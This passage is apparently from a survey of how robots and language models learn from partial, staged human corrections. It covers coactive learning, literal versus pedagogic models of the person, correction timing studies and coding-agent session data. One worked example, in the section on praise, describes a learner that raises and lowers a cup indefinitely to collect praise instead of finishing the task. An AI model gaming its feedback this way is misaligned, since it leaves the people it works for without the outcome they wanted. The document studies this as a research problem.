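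The basic assumption is only that the corrected result is better than the original. Shivaswamy and Joachims tested this on the web searches of 16 students. They moved the results that each student had clicked to the top of the list and asked human judges to rank the results by relevance. The new list was better than the original in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%. In most of the remaining cases, the two lists were the same.

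Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, applied the idea to two robots, one doing household chores and the other working at a grocery checkout. People could pick a better trajectory from a list or move a single point of the robot's path. The researchers compared their coactive learner with one that treated every correction as the best possible trajectory. Experts had rated thousands of trajectories from 1 to 5, and each learner's score was the rating of its top choice divided by the highest rating available, averaged over 20 corrections:

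| Method | Checkout tasks | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Coactive learner | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Treats each correction as optimal | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.57 | 0.44 |

At the checkout, treating corrections as optimal was worse than not learning from people at all. Jain and colleagues explain that this learner collects more and more contradictory examples. Staged corrections produce such contradictions. If a person lowers the cup today and straightens it tomorrow, a robot that treats each result as optimal must conclude both that the best cup is low and tilted and that it is low and upright. Treating each correction only as an improvement avoids this contradiction, because low and tilted can be better than high and tilted while low and upright is better still.

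The two learners also used different update methods, so the gap is not due only to how they interpreted corrections. But the weaker learner still performed much worse even though the researchers gave it an advantage by choosing one of its settings with hindsight. In a small user study, five people trained the checkout robot to their satisfaction in an average of 5.5 minutes per task, usually with about five corrections. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) extended the theory to experts who can make only small, local improvements, and measured success by how little work the expert had to do.

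The weaker reading is safer for the cup because lowering it is an improvement whether or not the tilt matters. For the grocery bag, that reading is wrong at the first push, which leaves a person who minds squeezing slightly worse off. If both weights start at zero, the coactive update changes the weights for progress and squeeze to 0.5 and 0.3, so a squeezed bag now scores higher. The second push adds 0.5 and −0.3, which brings the weights to 1 and 0 and removes the error. Comparing only the start with the end gives the same weights without the temporary error. When a step may do temporary harm, a coactive learner should therefore wait for the end of the series, which again requires estimating whether the person has finished.

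The drawback of this caution is that a coactive learner learns nothing about tilt from someone who could easily have straightened the cup but chose to leave it tilted.

### Edits to a draft

People who write with a language model often correct it in stages too. They may fix the greeting of an email now and leave its tone for later. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three ways to learn from such an edit:

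- A developer can train the model to produce the edited text, as though it were the right answer.
- The edited text can count as better than the draft, as in coactive learning.
- The amount of editing can serve as a cost, so that a draft nobody changes has a cost of zero.

Misra and colleagues warn that training on the edited text can mislead the model if the user only partly improved the draft. The edit cost can also mislead when edits are incomplete. Fixing one fault out of five produces the same small cost as fixing the only fault in a draft, and a user who gives up and changes nothing appears fully satisfied.

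Their solution is to train a separate version of the model on each kind of signal, along with one that combines the first two. An algorithm then tries all the versions during use and increasingly chooses the ones whose drafts people edit least. In two simulated writing domains, this did better than relying on any single signal. But because the algorithm chooses versions by how little people edit their drafts, it would also favour a version whose faults people tend to put off fixing. The supporting theory assumes that a user has some chance of turning any draft into the best possible response in a single edit, which may not be true of someone who fixes one fault at a time.

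In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) assume only that the edited text is better than the draft. They point out that people usually fix some errors but rarely make the whole text as good as it could be. Their method learned faster than conventional training, in which a person chooses between two outputs of the model. This held for film reviews, summaries and a general assistant, even when the improvements were small or noisy. Even an incomplete edit has an advantage over such a choice, because the user can introduce something the model would not have produced by itself.

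### Links between corrections in later work

Later research has mostly left aside the question of how one correction depends on another. Dylan Losey, who worked on the grocery bag study, returned to treating each piece of evidence separately a year later in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022). The robot learns to score whatever the person shows it above slight variations of the same motion, so it can learn tasks for which nobody has defined features. But this in effect assumes that the person has finished. If the person's correction leaves a cup low and tilted, the robot learns to score slightly more upright variations below the tilted one.

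In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers and classed corrections as relative feedback, because a correction compares one behaviour with another. They note that all feedback in a sequence could be seen as relative to what came before, but they count only direct comparisons as relative.

In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), Wang and Fitzgerald propose that the timing of a correction, as well as its direction, gives clues about the person's goal. They assume that a person finds a robot's behaviour steadily worse until they intervene. Using this assumption, they forecast the time left before a correction with an average error of about one second. A robot that could predict when the next correction was due could judge much better whether to wait for it. However, their data contained only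 motions that somebody went on to correct, so the method estimates when a correction will come, not whether one will. The forecasts also used the true goal, and the method learns from each correction independently of earlier ones.

Earlier corrections can also become misleading as the robot improves. Suppose a person nudges the arm down from 40 centimetres, and the robot stores 30 centimetres as the target. Once the arm has learned to travel at 20 centimetres, that target would move it back up. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) identifies this problem in methods that turn corrections into exact targets, and avoids it by not fixing a single target for each correction.

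A different kind of dependence arises when a person only nudges the robot instead of taking over. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026), which is about removing one user's corrections from a robot that has learned from several, models the recorded action as a mixture:

recorded action = (1 − strength) × robot's action + strength × person's preferred action

At a strength of 0.3, 70% of the recorded correction is what the robot would have done anyway, including whatever earlier users taught it. If the robot learns by imitating the record, it treats its own behavior as what the person wanted. For example, if a cup stays tilted during a gentle downward push, the record would include the tilt, and the robot would learn it as though the person had chosen it.

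## Choosing between a literal and a teaching model of the person

The cup calculations so far have assumed a literal person, who acts directly on the objective and pushes the cup down thinking only about the cup. A pedagogic person knows that the robot is learning and chooses the push partly for what the robot will conclude from it. This person has a reason to avoid leaving a misleading impression, so the robot may learn more from a fault they leave uncorrected than from one a literal person leaves.

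### The lawn and the path

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) explain the difference with a robot that watches someone walk to a goal. The robot knows that walking on the pavement is fine and has to work out whether walking on the grass is fine too. If it is, the two routes are equally good, so a literal person takes either with equal probability. A pedagogic person always takes the grass, because only that shows the robot that the grass is fine. If the grass is off limits, both keep to the pavement.

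Suppose the robot starts with equal beliefs and the person walks on the pavement. A literal learner, which assumes that the person is literal, puts the chance that the grass is fine at 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1), or 33%. A pedagogic learner, which assumes that the person is teaching, puts it at zero, because a teacher would have used the grass. (Many researchers call this a pragmatic learner, since it treats actions the way a listener treats implicatures.)

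Either learner can be wrong about whether the person is teaching. A pedagogic learner that watches a literal person take the pavement by chance becomes certain of something that may be false, while a literal learner that watches a teacher only ends up less certain than it could have been.

With equal starting beliefs, the two people and the two learners form a chain:

literal person: P₀(action given objective) ∝ exp(reward of the action)

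literal learner: B₀(objective given action) ∝ P₀(action given objective)

pedagogic person: P₁(action given objective) ∝ B₀(objective given action)

pedagogic learner: B₁(objective given action) ∝ P₁(action given objective)

This pedagogic person favours informative actions but does not always pick the most informative one. Further levels are possible, with a person who teaches the pedagogic learner, a learner who expects that, and so on. In theory, each further level helps, as long as the person and the learner both move to it.

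### Which mistake costs more

A designer often cannot tell whether people will teach. Milli and Dragan proved that one of the two possible mistakes is never worse than the other. Let U(person, learner) be a payoff that both sides share, such as how often the learner identifies the objective. Then:

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

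1. The pedagogic learner is the best possible response to a pedagogic person, so a literal learner cannot do better with that person.
2. The pedagogic person has adapted to the literal learner, so the two do at least as well together as the literal learner does with a literal person.
3. The literal learner is the best possible response to a literal person, so a pedagogic learner cannot do better with that person.

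It follows that a literal learner with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic learner with a literal person.

The lawn gives a simple illustration. Suppose the grass is fine on four lawns out of five, the robot knows this, and it has to guess after watching one walk. These are the shares of lawns it gets right:

| | Pedagogic person | Literal person |
|---|---|---|
| Literal learner | 80% | 80% |
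| Pedagogic learner | 100% | 60% |

The literal learner always guesses that the grass is fine, because even after the person walks on the pavement, the chance that the grass is fine is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2), or 67%. The pedagogic learner takes any walk on the pavement to mean that the grass is prohibited. It is always right when the person is teaching, but when the person is literal, it misjudges half of the lawns where the grass is fine.

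The theorem ranks payoffs but does not show that any of them is good. In this example, the literal learner would have scored the same 80% without watching anyone. The theorem guarantees that the literal learner's worst case is at least as good as the pedagogic learner's. It does not guarantee a better average, because that depends on how many people teach. Here the pedagogic learner gets more lawns right if more than half of the people teach.

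The proof also needs three assumptions. The person and the learner must want the same outcome. Each learner must draw the best possible conclusions given the kind of person it assumes. People who try to teach must do at least as well with a literal learner as they would have done without trying. Milli and Dragan allow people to be irrational in any other way. The last assumption can fail if, for example, someone presses the cup almost to the table for emphasis and a literal learner concludes that they want it carried that low.

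### What people do when asked to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from an experiment in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). Sixty people moved a marker across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The grid also had orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or subtracted 2 points per step, which gives eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe. Half of them just played for points. The others also learned that a partner would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that the partner's points would add to their own bonus.

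People with a partner visited a wider variety of safe colours than the others did, and recrossed tiles an average of 1.38 times per round, compared with 0.10. They won about as many points. A standard literal algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning recovered the reward function better from their moves, which supports the second step of the proof with real people.

For their own test, Milli and Dragan took the models of the person from a follow-up by Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. In it, the pedagogic person plans as though each step earned:

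points on the grid + κ × rise in a literal learner's belief in the true reward function

The number κ (kappa) sets how much the person cares about teaching. Each learner watched a participant's moves and guessed which of the eight reward functions was the true one. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic learner did significantly worse with people who were just playing than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. The literal learner also did slightly better than the pedagogic one when people were trying to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant. The theory had predicted that the pedagogic learner would do better in that case.

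One reason may be that some people asked to teach did not really teach. The pedagogic model fit better for only 70.0% of them, while the literal model fit better for 89.7% of those who were just playing. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70.0% taught and the rest played literally, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal learner's accuracy barely changed.

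This doesn't explain the whole gap, because even at 90% the pedagogic learner would have beaten the literal one. In the lawn example, too, a 70% share of teachers would be more than enough to favour the pedagogic learner. Milli and Dragan conclude that people depart from the pedagogic model in other, unidentified ways, and that these departures harm the literal learner less.

The model's settings may also have affected the result. Ho and colleagues had chosen them so that simulated paths looked roughly like people's, and the pedagogic learner might have done better with different settings. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this version of the pedagogic model is fragile, but weaker evidence about pedagogic learners in general.

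Results from human observers are more favourable. The 2018 follow-up showed each of 464 demonstrations to four new people and asked them which colours were safe. Two of the four were told that the player was trying to show them this. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) reports that the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 1.5 when the player really was teaching, but only by a factor of 1.14 when the observer was told to expect teaching. The benefit of expecting teaching was not significantly smaller when the player had not been teaching. So people may be able to expect teaching without drawing the false conclusions that the pedagogic learner drew, though an effect this small leaves considerable doubt.

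Both effects depend on people knowing how to teach through their actions, and in some tasks they don't seem to. *Show or Tell?* (2020) found that most people who had to teach a game by demonstration played for the highest score. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of people playing alone. When they played less than perfectly, the researchers found no clear teaching strategy, such as collecting a single object to show its value.

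### Predicting people and inferring what they want

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pedagogic learner by giving it a more accurate model of people, but its guesses from people's moves were no more accurate. They mixed the two models, so that the simulated person took each step from the pedagogic model with some probability and otherwise from the literal one. An equal mixture predicted the teaching group best, but even a mixture with only 1% of one model predicted far better than either model alone, probably because each pure model gives almost no probability to some of the things people did.

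Milli and Dragan then proved that a model can predict people better and still be worse for inferring their aims. Their proof is an abstract example with nine observations, and the numbers carry over to the cup. Suppose three people care only about height and six care about height and tilt:

| Who and what they did | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height only: lowered the cup and said "done" | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
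| Height only: lowered the cup silently | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Height and tilt: lowered the cup silently | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Height and tilt: lowered and straightened it | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The last two columns give the probability that each model assigns to the action, given what the person cares about. Multiplying these over all nine people shows how well each model predicts behaviour:

Model A: (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ ≈ 0.0033

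Model B: (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ ≈ 0.0008

Model A predicts the group four times as well. A robot, however, has to work in the other direction, from the action to what the person cares about. Only the three silent corrections are ambiguous. If the robot starts with equal beliefs, Model A gives each possibility a probability of 1/2 after a silent correction. Model B gives 1/3 to height only and 2/3 to height and tilt. The probabilities that the models assign to the true answers are then:

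Model A: (1/2)³ = 1/8 = 0.125

Model B: (1/3) × (2/3)² = 4/27 ≈ 0.148

So Model B is better for inference. The last line of the published proof has an exponent of 3, which would give 8/81. That is less than 1/8 and would contradict the claim. The exponent should be 2, because only two of the silent people cared about tilt, and with that correction the claim holds.

The example relies on a wrong starting belief. The robot starts by treating the two possibilities as equally likely, although twice as many people care about both faults as about height alone. This is why Model A scores lower even though it matches the behaviour of these nine people exactly. If the robot started from 1/3 for height alone and 2/3 for both faults, Model A would score 4/27 (about 0.148) and Model B 16/125 (0.128).

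In the tile experiment, every participant played all eight reward functions, so equal starting beliefs were correct and the problem must have had another cause. When neither model is exactly right, one can predict better because of details unrelated to the objective. For example, a model of corrections might describe very accurately how fast people push but be wrong about which fault they fix first. Designers should therefore test how well a model of the person recovers objectives they already know, as well as how well it predicts the next action.

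### One fix or a whole lesson

For partial corrections, a pedagogic learner also has to assume how much of the person's behaviour is part of the lesson. If we remove the slips from the earlier calculation for the unfinished reading, someone who cares only about height always lowers the cup. After a push down, a literal learner still puts the chance that tilt matters at 33%.

Now suppose the learner treats this one push as the whole lesson. A teacher who cares about both faults would prefer to straighten the cup, because nobody who cares only about height would do that. Straightening it would bring the literal learner's belief in the truth to 1, and lowering it would bring that belief to only 1/3. Under the formula for the pedagogic person, this teacher therefore lowers the cup with probability (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1), or 25%. The pedagogic learner's estimate that tilt matters is then:

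0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 20%

Two more rounds of the same reasoning bring it down to 14% and then 11%. If the teacher always chose the clearest signal, as in the lawn example, it would be zero. The push is the same in every case, but the more the robot expects to be taught, the more likely it thinks the tilt is acceptable.

The estimate does not fall in this way if the lesson is the whole series of corrections. A teacher who cares about both faults can lower the cup and then straighten it, or do the reverse. The robot will know everything by the end, so the teacher has no reason to prefer one order and starts with the height half the time. The first push therefore leaves the estimate at 33%. The robot is in the same position as the children whose teacher broke off after showing them the squeak. A teacher who also wants the robot to be right along the way might still start with the tilt, which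 would restore some of the evidence.

Once the lesson is over, a missing correction is stronger evidence from a teacher than from a literal person. Suppose the cup is nearly at the table. A literal person who cares about tilt might straighten the cup only 60% of the time, while a teacher who cares might do so 95% of the time because they are also thinking of future cups. If the person finishes without correcting the tilt, a 50% starting probability that tilt matters falls to 29% for the literal person (0.4 ÷ 1.4) and about 5% for the teacher (0.05 ÷ 1.05).

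The first part of a good lesson can mislead an observer about its goal. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a simulated dog stands one step from its door, and a teacher uses rewards and punishments to train it to walk home from anywhere on a short path. The fastest method, which takes 11 steps on average, first drives the dog away from the door to the far end of the path and then reverses the training. An observer who took the first few steps as the whole lesson would conclude that the teacher wanted the dog to walk away from home.

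*Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (Wang, Wang and Shafto, 2020) models lessons that arrive one item at a time. After each item, the teacher and the learner both recalculate what every possible next item would mean, given what the learner now believes. In the paper's simulations, this is considerably faster than ordinary Bayesian learning. For partial corrections, though, it amounts to repeating the one-push calculation. The teacher chooses each item for what it conveys at that moment, without planning ahead, and the two sides carry their reasoning about each other to its limit. In the cup example, a learner who reasoned this way would rule out a tilt problem after the first push. The paper also tests what happens when the two sides start from slightly different assumptions, but a person who isn't teaching at all differs from the model by much more than that.

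### The case for expecting to be taught

The main argument for pedagogic learners begins with "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper introduced a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. Both therefore gain when the person teaches and the robot learns, so teaching doesn't have to be a separate goal.

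Their example shows why an expert should not always demonstrate the best action. A person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. The person makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. The person's best output is two staples, worth 1.02, but a literal learner that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1.

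Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated 500 reward functions in a navigation task. The robot estimated the reward function better after watching a teacher that visited several good areas than after watching an expert that went straight to the best one. The robot was a literal learner in both the example and the simulation, so the results show that people should teach, but not that the robot should assume they are teaching.

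Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, put a pedagogic learner together with a pedagogic person. In their simulated kitchen, a person wants one of several meals and the robot has to help without being told which. In one case, the person wants soup, which has no spinach, and the robot expects salad. On the second turn the person waits. A pedagogic learner reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, and it switches to soup. A literal learner sees the same actions and fails to work out the recipe. With four recipes, the pairs cooked the right meal this often:

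| How consistently the person chooses | Both literal | Both pedagogic |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always chooses the best action | 71% | 100% |

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a similar advantage in larger cooking games. These gains are large, but the comparison changes the person and the robot together. It doesn't test a pedagogic learner with a literal person, the pairing Milli and Dragan warn about. A literal person may wait because they are looking for a knife, and a pedagogic learner could mistake the wait for a signal.

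Two sides that both want to communicate can also settle on different codes. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Matching colours is the natural convention, but the reverse would work just as well if both sides expected it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their best solutions assume perfect coordination beforehand, which designers cannot program into people.

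Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, answer Milli and Dragan directly. They argue that a literal learner can leave a person with no way to correct it. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. For one shape, the person's next block has to go on the side. For the other, it can go on the side or on top. This has the same structure as the lawn. If the robot initially gives the first shape a probability b, then after a block on the side a literal learner raises it only to:

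2b ÷ (1 + b)

If b is below 1/3, the result is below 1/2, and the robot builds the second shape whatever the person does. Assuming the person is more rational doesn't help, because putting the block on the side is perfectly rational for either shape. A pedagogic learner reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top, so a person who puts it on the side must want the first.

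The same thing can happen with the cup. Suppose the robot is 80% sure that tilt matters, and the person, who cares only about height, pushes the cup down. A literal learner that expects one fix at a time is still 67% sure that tilt matters, so it straightens the cup unnecessarily. The person could not have prevented this with any single push. The same problem is hidden in the literal learner's 80% in the lawn table. All its errors are on lawns where the grass is off limits, and nobody there can communicate that by walking.

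This is a good reason not to judge learners only by their average score or their worst case, but it does not refute Milli and Dragan. If literal people want the second shape and happen to put the block on the side, the pedagogic learner is certain they want the other shape and builds it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that even when the model of the person is inaccurate, a pedagogic learner gives people more control because it responds more to what they do. But that control is of little use to someone who doesn't know which signal stands for which goal. Their proof covers perfectly rational players in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty, and they tested it only in simulated block-building. A person who can push again or say "leave the tilt" also has a much better chance of correcting the learner than one who has a single move.

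Other recent tests also use artificial teachers. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained pairs of simulated robot arms to stack blocks, with 35 possible goals. The teacher earned an extra reward when its goal was clear from its movements, and the learner earned one when it could infer its own goal from its own movements. Pairs trained this way learned faster than pairs trained without these rewards, especially from few demonstrations. But the teacher also told the learner whether each guess about the goal was right, which a robot holding a coffee cup would not usually be told.

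*Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022) contains a more cautious rule for learning from omissions. Its tutor picks coloured balls, and purple ones are the most common. The learner concludes that purple doesn't matter only after the tutor has picked it less often than expected five times in a row. Similarly, a robot could wait until the person has left the cup's tilt alone on five deliveries in a row before concluding that the tilt doesn't matter. If someone who minds the tilt leaves it alone on 40% of deliveries, and each delivery is independent, the chance of this happening five times in a row is about 1%. But if the person puts off the correction every day, the robot will still wrongly conclude that the tilt doesn't matter.

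## Checking the model against how people order their feedback

The cup calculations used invented numbers for how people give feedback. In them, someone who fixes one fault at a time is equally likely to start with the height or the tilt, and someone who still means to fix the tilt has a 0.3 probability of doing so in each half-second. Real people might always start with the worst fault, or watch for a long time before acting. Several studies show how people order, time and withhold feedback, though most of the researchers were studying something else.

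### What people would teach first

In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) asked 34 people how they would help a robot learn. Each person watched six videos. Three showed a simulated cleaning robot learning to collect dirt without hitting the furniture, and three showed a simulated arm learning to push a box of medication towards a patient. The videos showed each robot early, midway and late in its training. After every video, participants described in their own words what they would do, which gave 204 responses.

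Some people split the task into ordered steps. One wanted the arm to "concentrate more on grasping the medication before anything else". Another wanted the cleaning robot to go to the nearest dirt, then to the furthest, then to the exit. These people had later steps in mind when they described the first one, as the unfinished reading assumes. They also made this clear, since anyone who hears "before anything else" knows that more is coming, whereas a push on a robot arm includes no such signal.

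Hilpert and colleagues also saw tentative signs that people focused on subtasks at first and on the whole task towards the end of training. If so, a robot should expect early feedback to leave out more than late feedback does.

People sometimes judged a robot against its own past, crediting it with improving even when it was still doing the task badly. But in the noisily rational formula, the value of a behaviour depends only on the behaviour itself. Someone who judges progress might accept a robot carrying a cup at 30 centimetres today because it carried it at 40 yesterday, then correct the same 30 centimetres next week. If the robot had recorded 30 centimetres as acceptable, the correction would contradict that record.

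Other participants chose to hold back feedback. Some wanted the robot to explore alone or wanted to see whether it had really learned, some were satisfied with it, and one had run out of ideas. A robot would get the same silence from all of them, but only the satisfied participants fit the interpretation that silence means a person has finished giving feedback.

The main limit of the study is that participants only watched videos, which did not change in response to what they wrote. Hilpert and colleagues chose this design so that people would not have to adapt their teaching to a robot that misunderstood them, but it also meant that nobody gave a real series of corrections. A person who wanted to teach the grasp first could not find out whether the arm had learned it and then raise the next point. Any change between early and late responses may come from the robot's improvement rather than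 from a teaching plan. One researcher sorted most of the responses into themes, although colleagues reviewed the result.

Teachers also leave things out so that a beginner can cope. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Quick Chess, which starts children on a small board with only pawns and adds the king in the next game. A child who assumed that the first game covered all the rules of chess would wrongly conclude that chess has no king.

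Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, studied the order in which people choose examples when they teach a robot which objects can be grasped. If objects lie on a scale from easy to impossible, the shortest lesson is two borderline cases, one just graspable and one just not. People instead followed three strategies:

- Some began with the clearest cases at both ends of the scale and moved towards the borderline.
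- Some worked along the scale from one end to the other.
- Some showed only objects that can be grasped.

Suppose a teacher has shown a robot three graspable objects in a row. The teacher may be starting with the easiest objects and working toward ones that cannot be grasped, or may be showing only graspable objects. The examples so far fit both strategies, so the robot cannot tell from them whether an ungraspable object is still to come. It would also need information about how common each strategy is.

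### When people step in

Learning methods usually assume that people can tell when a robot is about to make a mistake, and that they correct it then. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested these assumptions in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, with 60 people who supervised a real robot arm. The arm carried coloured shapes to holes of the same colour, 64 times for each person. Without help, it would have succeeded 25% of the time for half of the participants and 75% of the time for the other half. The experimenters also varied how clearly the arm's movement showed where it was heading. They falsely told participants that the robot was learning from them and that their pay depended on its success.

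People corrected the better robot earlier than the worse one. The researchers had expected people to trust the better robot and so correct it later. When the arm moved directly to its goal, or exaggerated its movement to make the goal obvious, people stepped in with 14% to 16% of the planned path left for the better robot and 4% to 5% for the worse one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a clumsy one the benefit of the doubt.

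People also made different mistakes with the two robots. The first three rows of the table come from the study, and the last follows from them by Bayes' rule:

| | Worse robot | Better robot |
|---|---|---|
| Placements that would fail without help | 75% | 25% |
| Failing placements that people left alone | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successful placements that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Chance that a placement left alone would fail | 26% | 1% |

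Silence was therefore far less reassuring with the worse robot. Part of the gap arose because that robot failed more often. But even if both robots had failed half the time, silence would have lowered the chance of failure to 10% for the worse one and 3% for the better one.

Wang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion and advise designers to rely less on silence when a robot is highly competent. Instead of the values in the last row, they report 4.1% for the worse robot and 7.1% for the better one, but these figures do not fit the other rates in their paper. The missed and unnecessary corrections are more basic measurements, so designers should probably follow them and be more careful about relying on silence when the robot is bad at its job. An arm that carries a cup too high and at an angle does not look very competent, and the person may be silent because they are waiting to see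 whether it levels the cup by itself.

The study also gave some support to the effort penalties in correction models. People who put more force into a correction tended to place the shape more precisely, but the relationship was weak. With only ten people in each combination of conditions, smaller effects could easily have gone unnoticed. The researchers also treated each correction as independent in their timing analysis, so they may have overstated how certain those results are.

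*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, a later paper from the same laboratory, analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people doing this kind of task. People often waited until the robot had almost finished. Corrections early in the motion made up only 6.5% of the data, too few to analyse separately.

At the start of a correction, the robot has data on where the person took hold of it and which way they first moved it. Adding the moment at which they stepped in improved the estimate of where they wanted the shape to go, as long as the correction began within the first 90% of the motion. When the researchers included later corrections, timing made the estimate worse. Once the person had let go, timing added nothing, because people usually released the arm very close to the goal.

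A model that used several features of the robot's movement, such as whether the robot was heading towards the goal, also predicted corrections better than one that used only path efficiency, the noisily rational measure. The researchers trained both models on corrected and uncorrected motions, so the models predicted whether and when a first correction would come, but not whether a second would follow.

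Late corrections make it hard to learn from the silence that follows. In the 2025 study, people who corrected the worse robot on a clear path did so after about 15 seconds on average, when less than a second of the planned motion remained. A person who steps in that late and then does nothing may have had no time to do more. In the earlier calculation, five silent half-seconds lowered the chance of a tilt problem from 22% to 6.5%, which requires at least two and a half seconds in which the person could have acted.

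Some people miss a mistake when it happens and correct it afterwards. Suppose the cup tips and the person straightens it three seconds later. If the robot expected anyone who minded the tilt to act with probability 0.3 in each half-second, six intervals without a correction would lower its belief that tilt matters from 50% to 11%. The correction would then raise that belief again, but for three seconds the robot would have been learning the wrong thing. Participants in the 2025 study missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, so this problem may be worst while a person is still getting used to a robot. Wang and colleagues recommend learning mainly from the correction and giving less weight to the movement before it, particularly when the robot is not very competent.

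### Praise for a step on the way

People give praise in stages too. Someone training a dog to come home may praise it for turning round, then for each step, and finally for reaching the door. The early praise means "that's right, keep going", but a reinforcement learner treats it as a reward to collect.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) studied the difference in *People Teach with Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. According to Chuang and colleagues' summary, people tried to teach simulated learners to follow a path across a three-by-three grid to a goal. Standard reinforcement learners often failed because people's feedback gave some loops more praise than criticism. A learner could repeat such a loop indefinitely, collecting praise without ever reaching the goal.

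An invented example with the coffee cup shows how this happens. Suppose the person gives 1 unit of praise whenever the arm lowers the cup, says nothing when it rises, and gives 2 units when the cup reaches the table. The learner adds up all the praise it expects, and counts praise one step later at 0.9 of its value. With the cup already low, it compares two plans:

put the cup on the table: 2

raise and lower it for ever: 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … ≈ 4.7

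So the arm keeps moving the cup up and down. The person's feedback was accurate, since lowering the cup was a good step each time. The person could break the loop by subtracting 1 unit whenever the cup rose, but people who use praise to communicate have no reason to balance their rewards this way. A learner that considered only the reward for the next step would put the cup down, because that earns 2 immediately and raising it earns nothing.

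Ho and colleagues found that people could much more easily train a learner that treats praise as a sign that an action is correct than one that tries to accumulate praise. The first interpretation seems closer to what people mean by partial feedback, because they can praise a step without implying that the robot should repeat it or that the task is finished.

Chuang and colleagues then tested people on the task with the simulated dog, which a teacher has to drive away from its door before training it to come home. The researchers recruited 791 people online, and each trained up to three dogs, with a limit of 40 steps per dog. The dogs used different learning rules:

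| What the dog learned from | Dogs trained successfully |
|---|---|
| Immediate feedback only, with the latest counting most | 47% to 51% |
| Immediate feedback plus expected future rewards, discounted at 0.9 | 22% to 25% |
| The sum of all feedback for each action | 30% to 33% |
| The average of all feedback for each action | 26% to 27% |

Successful lessons took about 21 steps in the best group, compared with an average of 11 for the best possible teacher. The researchers removed 203 dogs that had learned faster than that average, reasoning that their teachers had probably been lucky. The true success rates were probably somewhat higher than the reported ones.

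They conclude that people teach best when a learner is predictable and responds strongly to the latest feedback. This may be largely because the learner has to undo the first half of the lesson. Suppose a dog has had full praise three times for walking away from the door. If it adds up or averages its feedback, it needs four full criticisms before its score for walking away drops below zero. The dog that learned best gives the newest feedback 90% of the weight, so one criticism is enough. A learner that gets its feedback in stages likewise has to be able to discard what it learned in the first stage. But a single mistake by the teacher can then also undo a good lesson.

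The order of the feedback mattered. Chuang and colleagues shuffled the feedback each person had given for a particular action on a particular tile, then gave it to simulated dogs. None of these dogs learned to go home. People had changed their feedback on the same action as the lesson went on, so a learner that ignored the order would have missed what they were teaching.

### Feedback in real use

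Records of everyday use show what people do when they want the result for themselves, whereas participants in experiments work on tasks that someone else has chosen. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses records of almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents, AI systems that read, write and run code. The developers had installed a tool that logs these sessions and agreed to share them publicly.

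In sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, users interrupted or objected on about half of all turns. Objections included corrections, rejections and reports that something still didn't work. The agent stopped to ask a question on only about 3% of turns.

These figures let us estimate how often one correction is followed by another. The sessions averaged about 13 messages from the user. If half of those contained an objection, a typical session had six or seven, and all but the last had another after it. An agent that treated each correction as the last would be wrong more than four times out of five. This estimate is rough because sessions vary greatly in length and a later objection may concern a new task.

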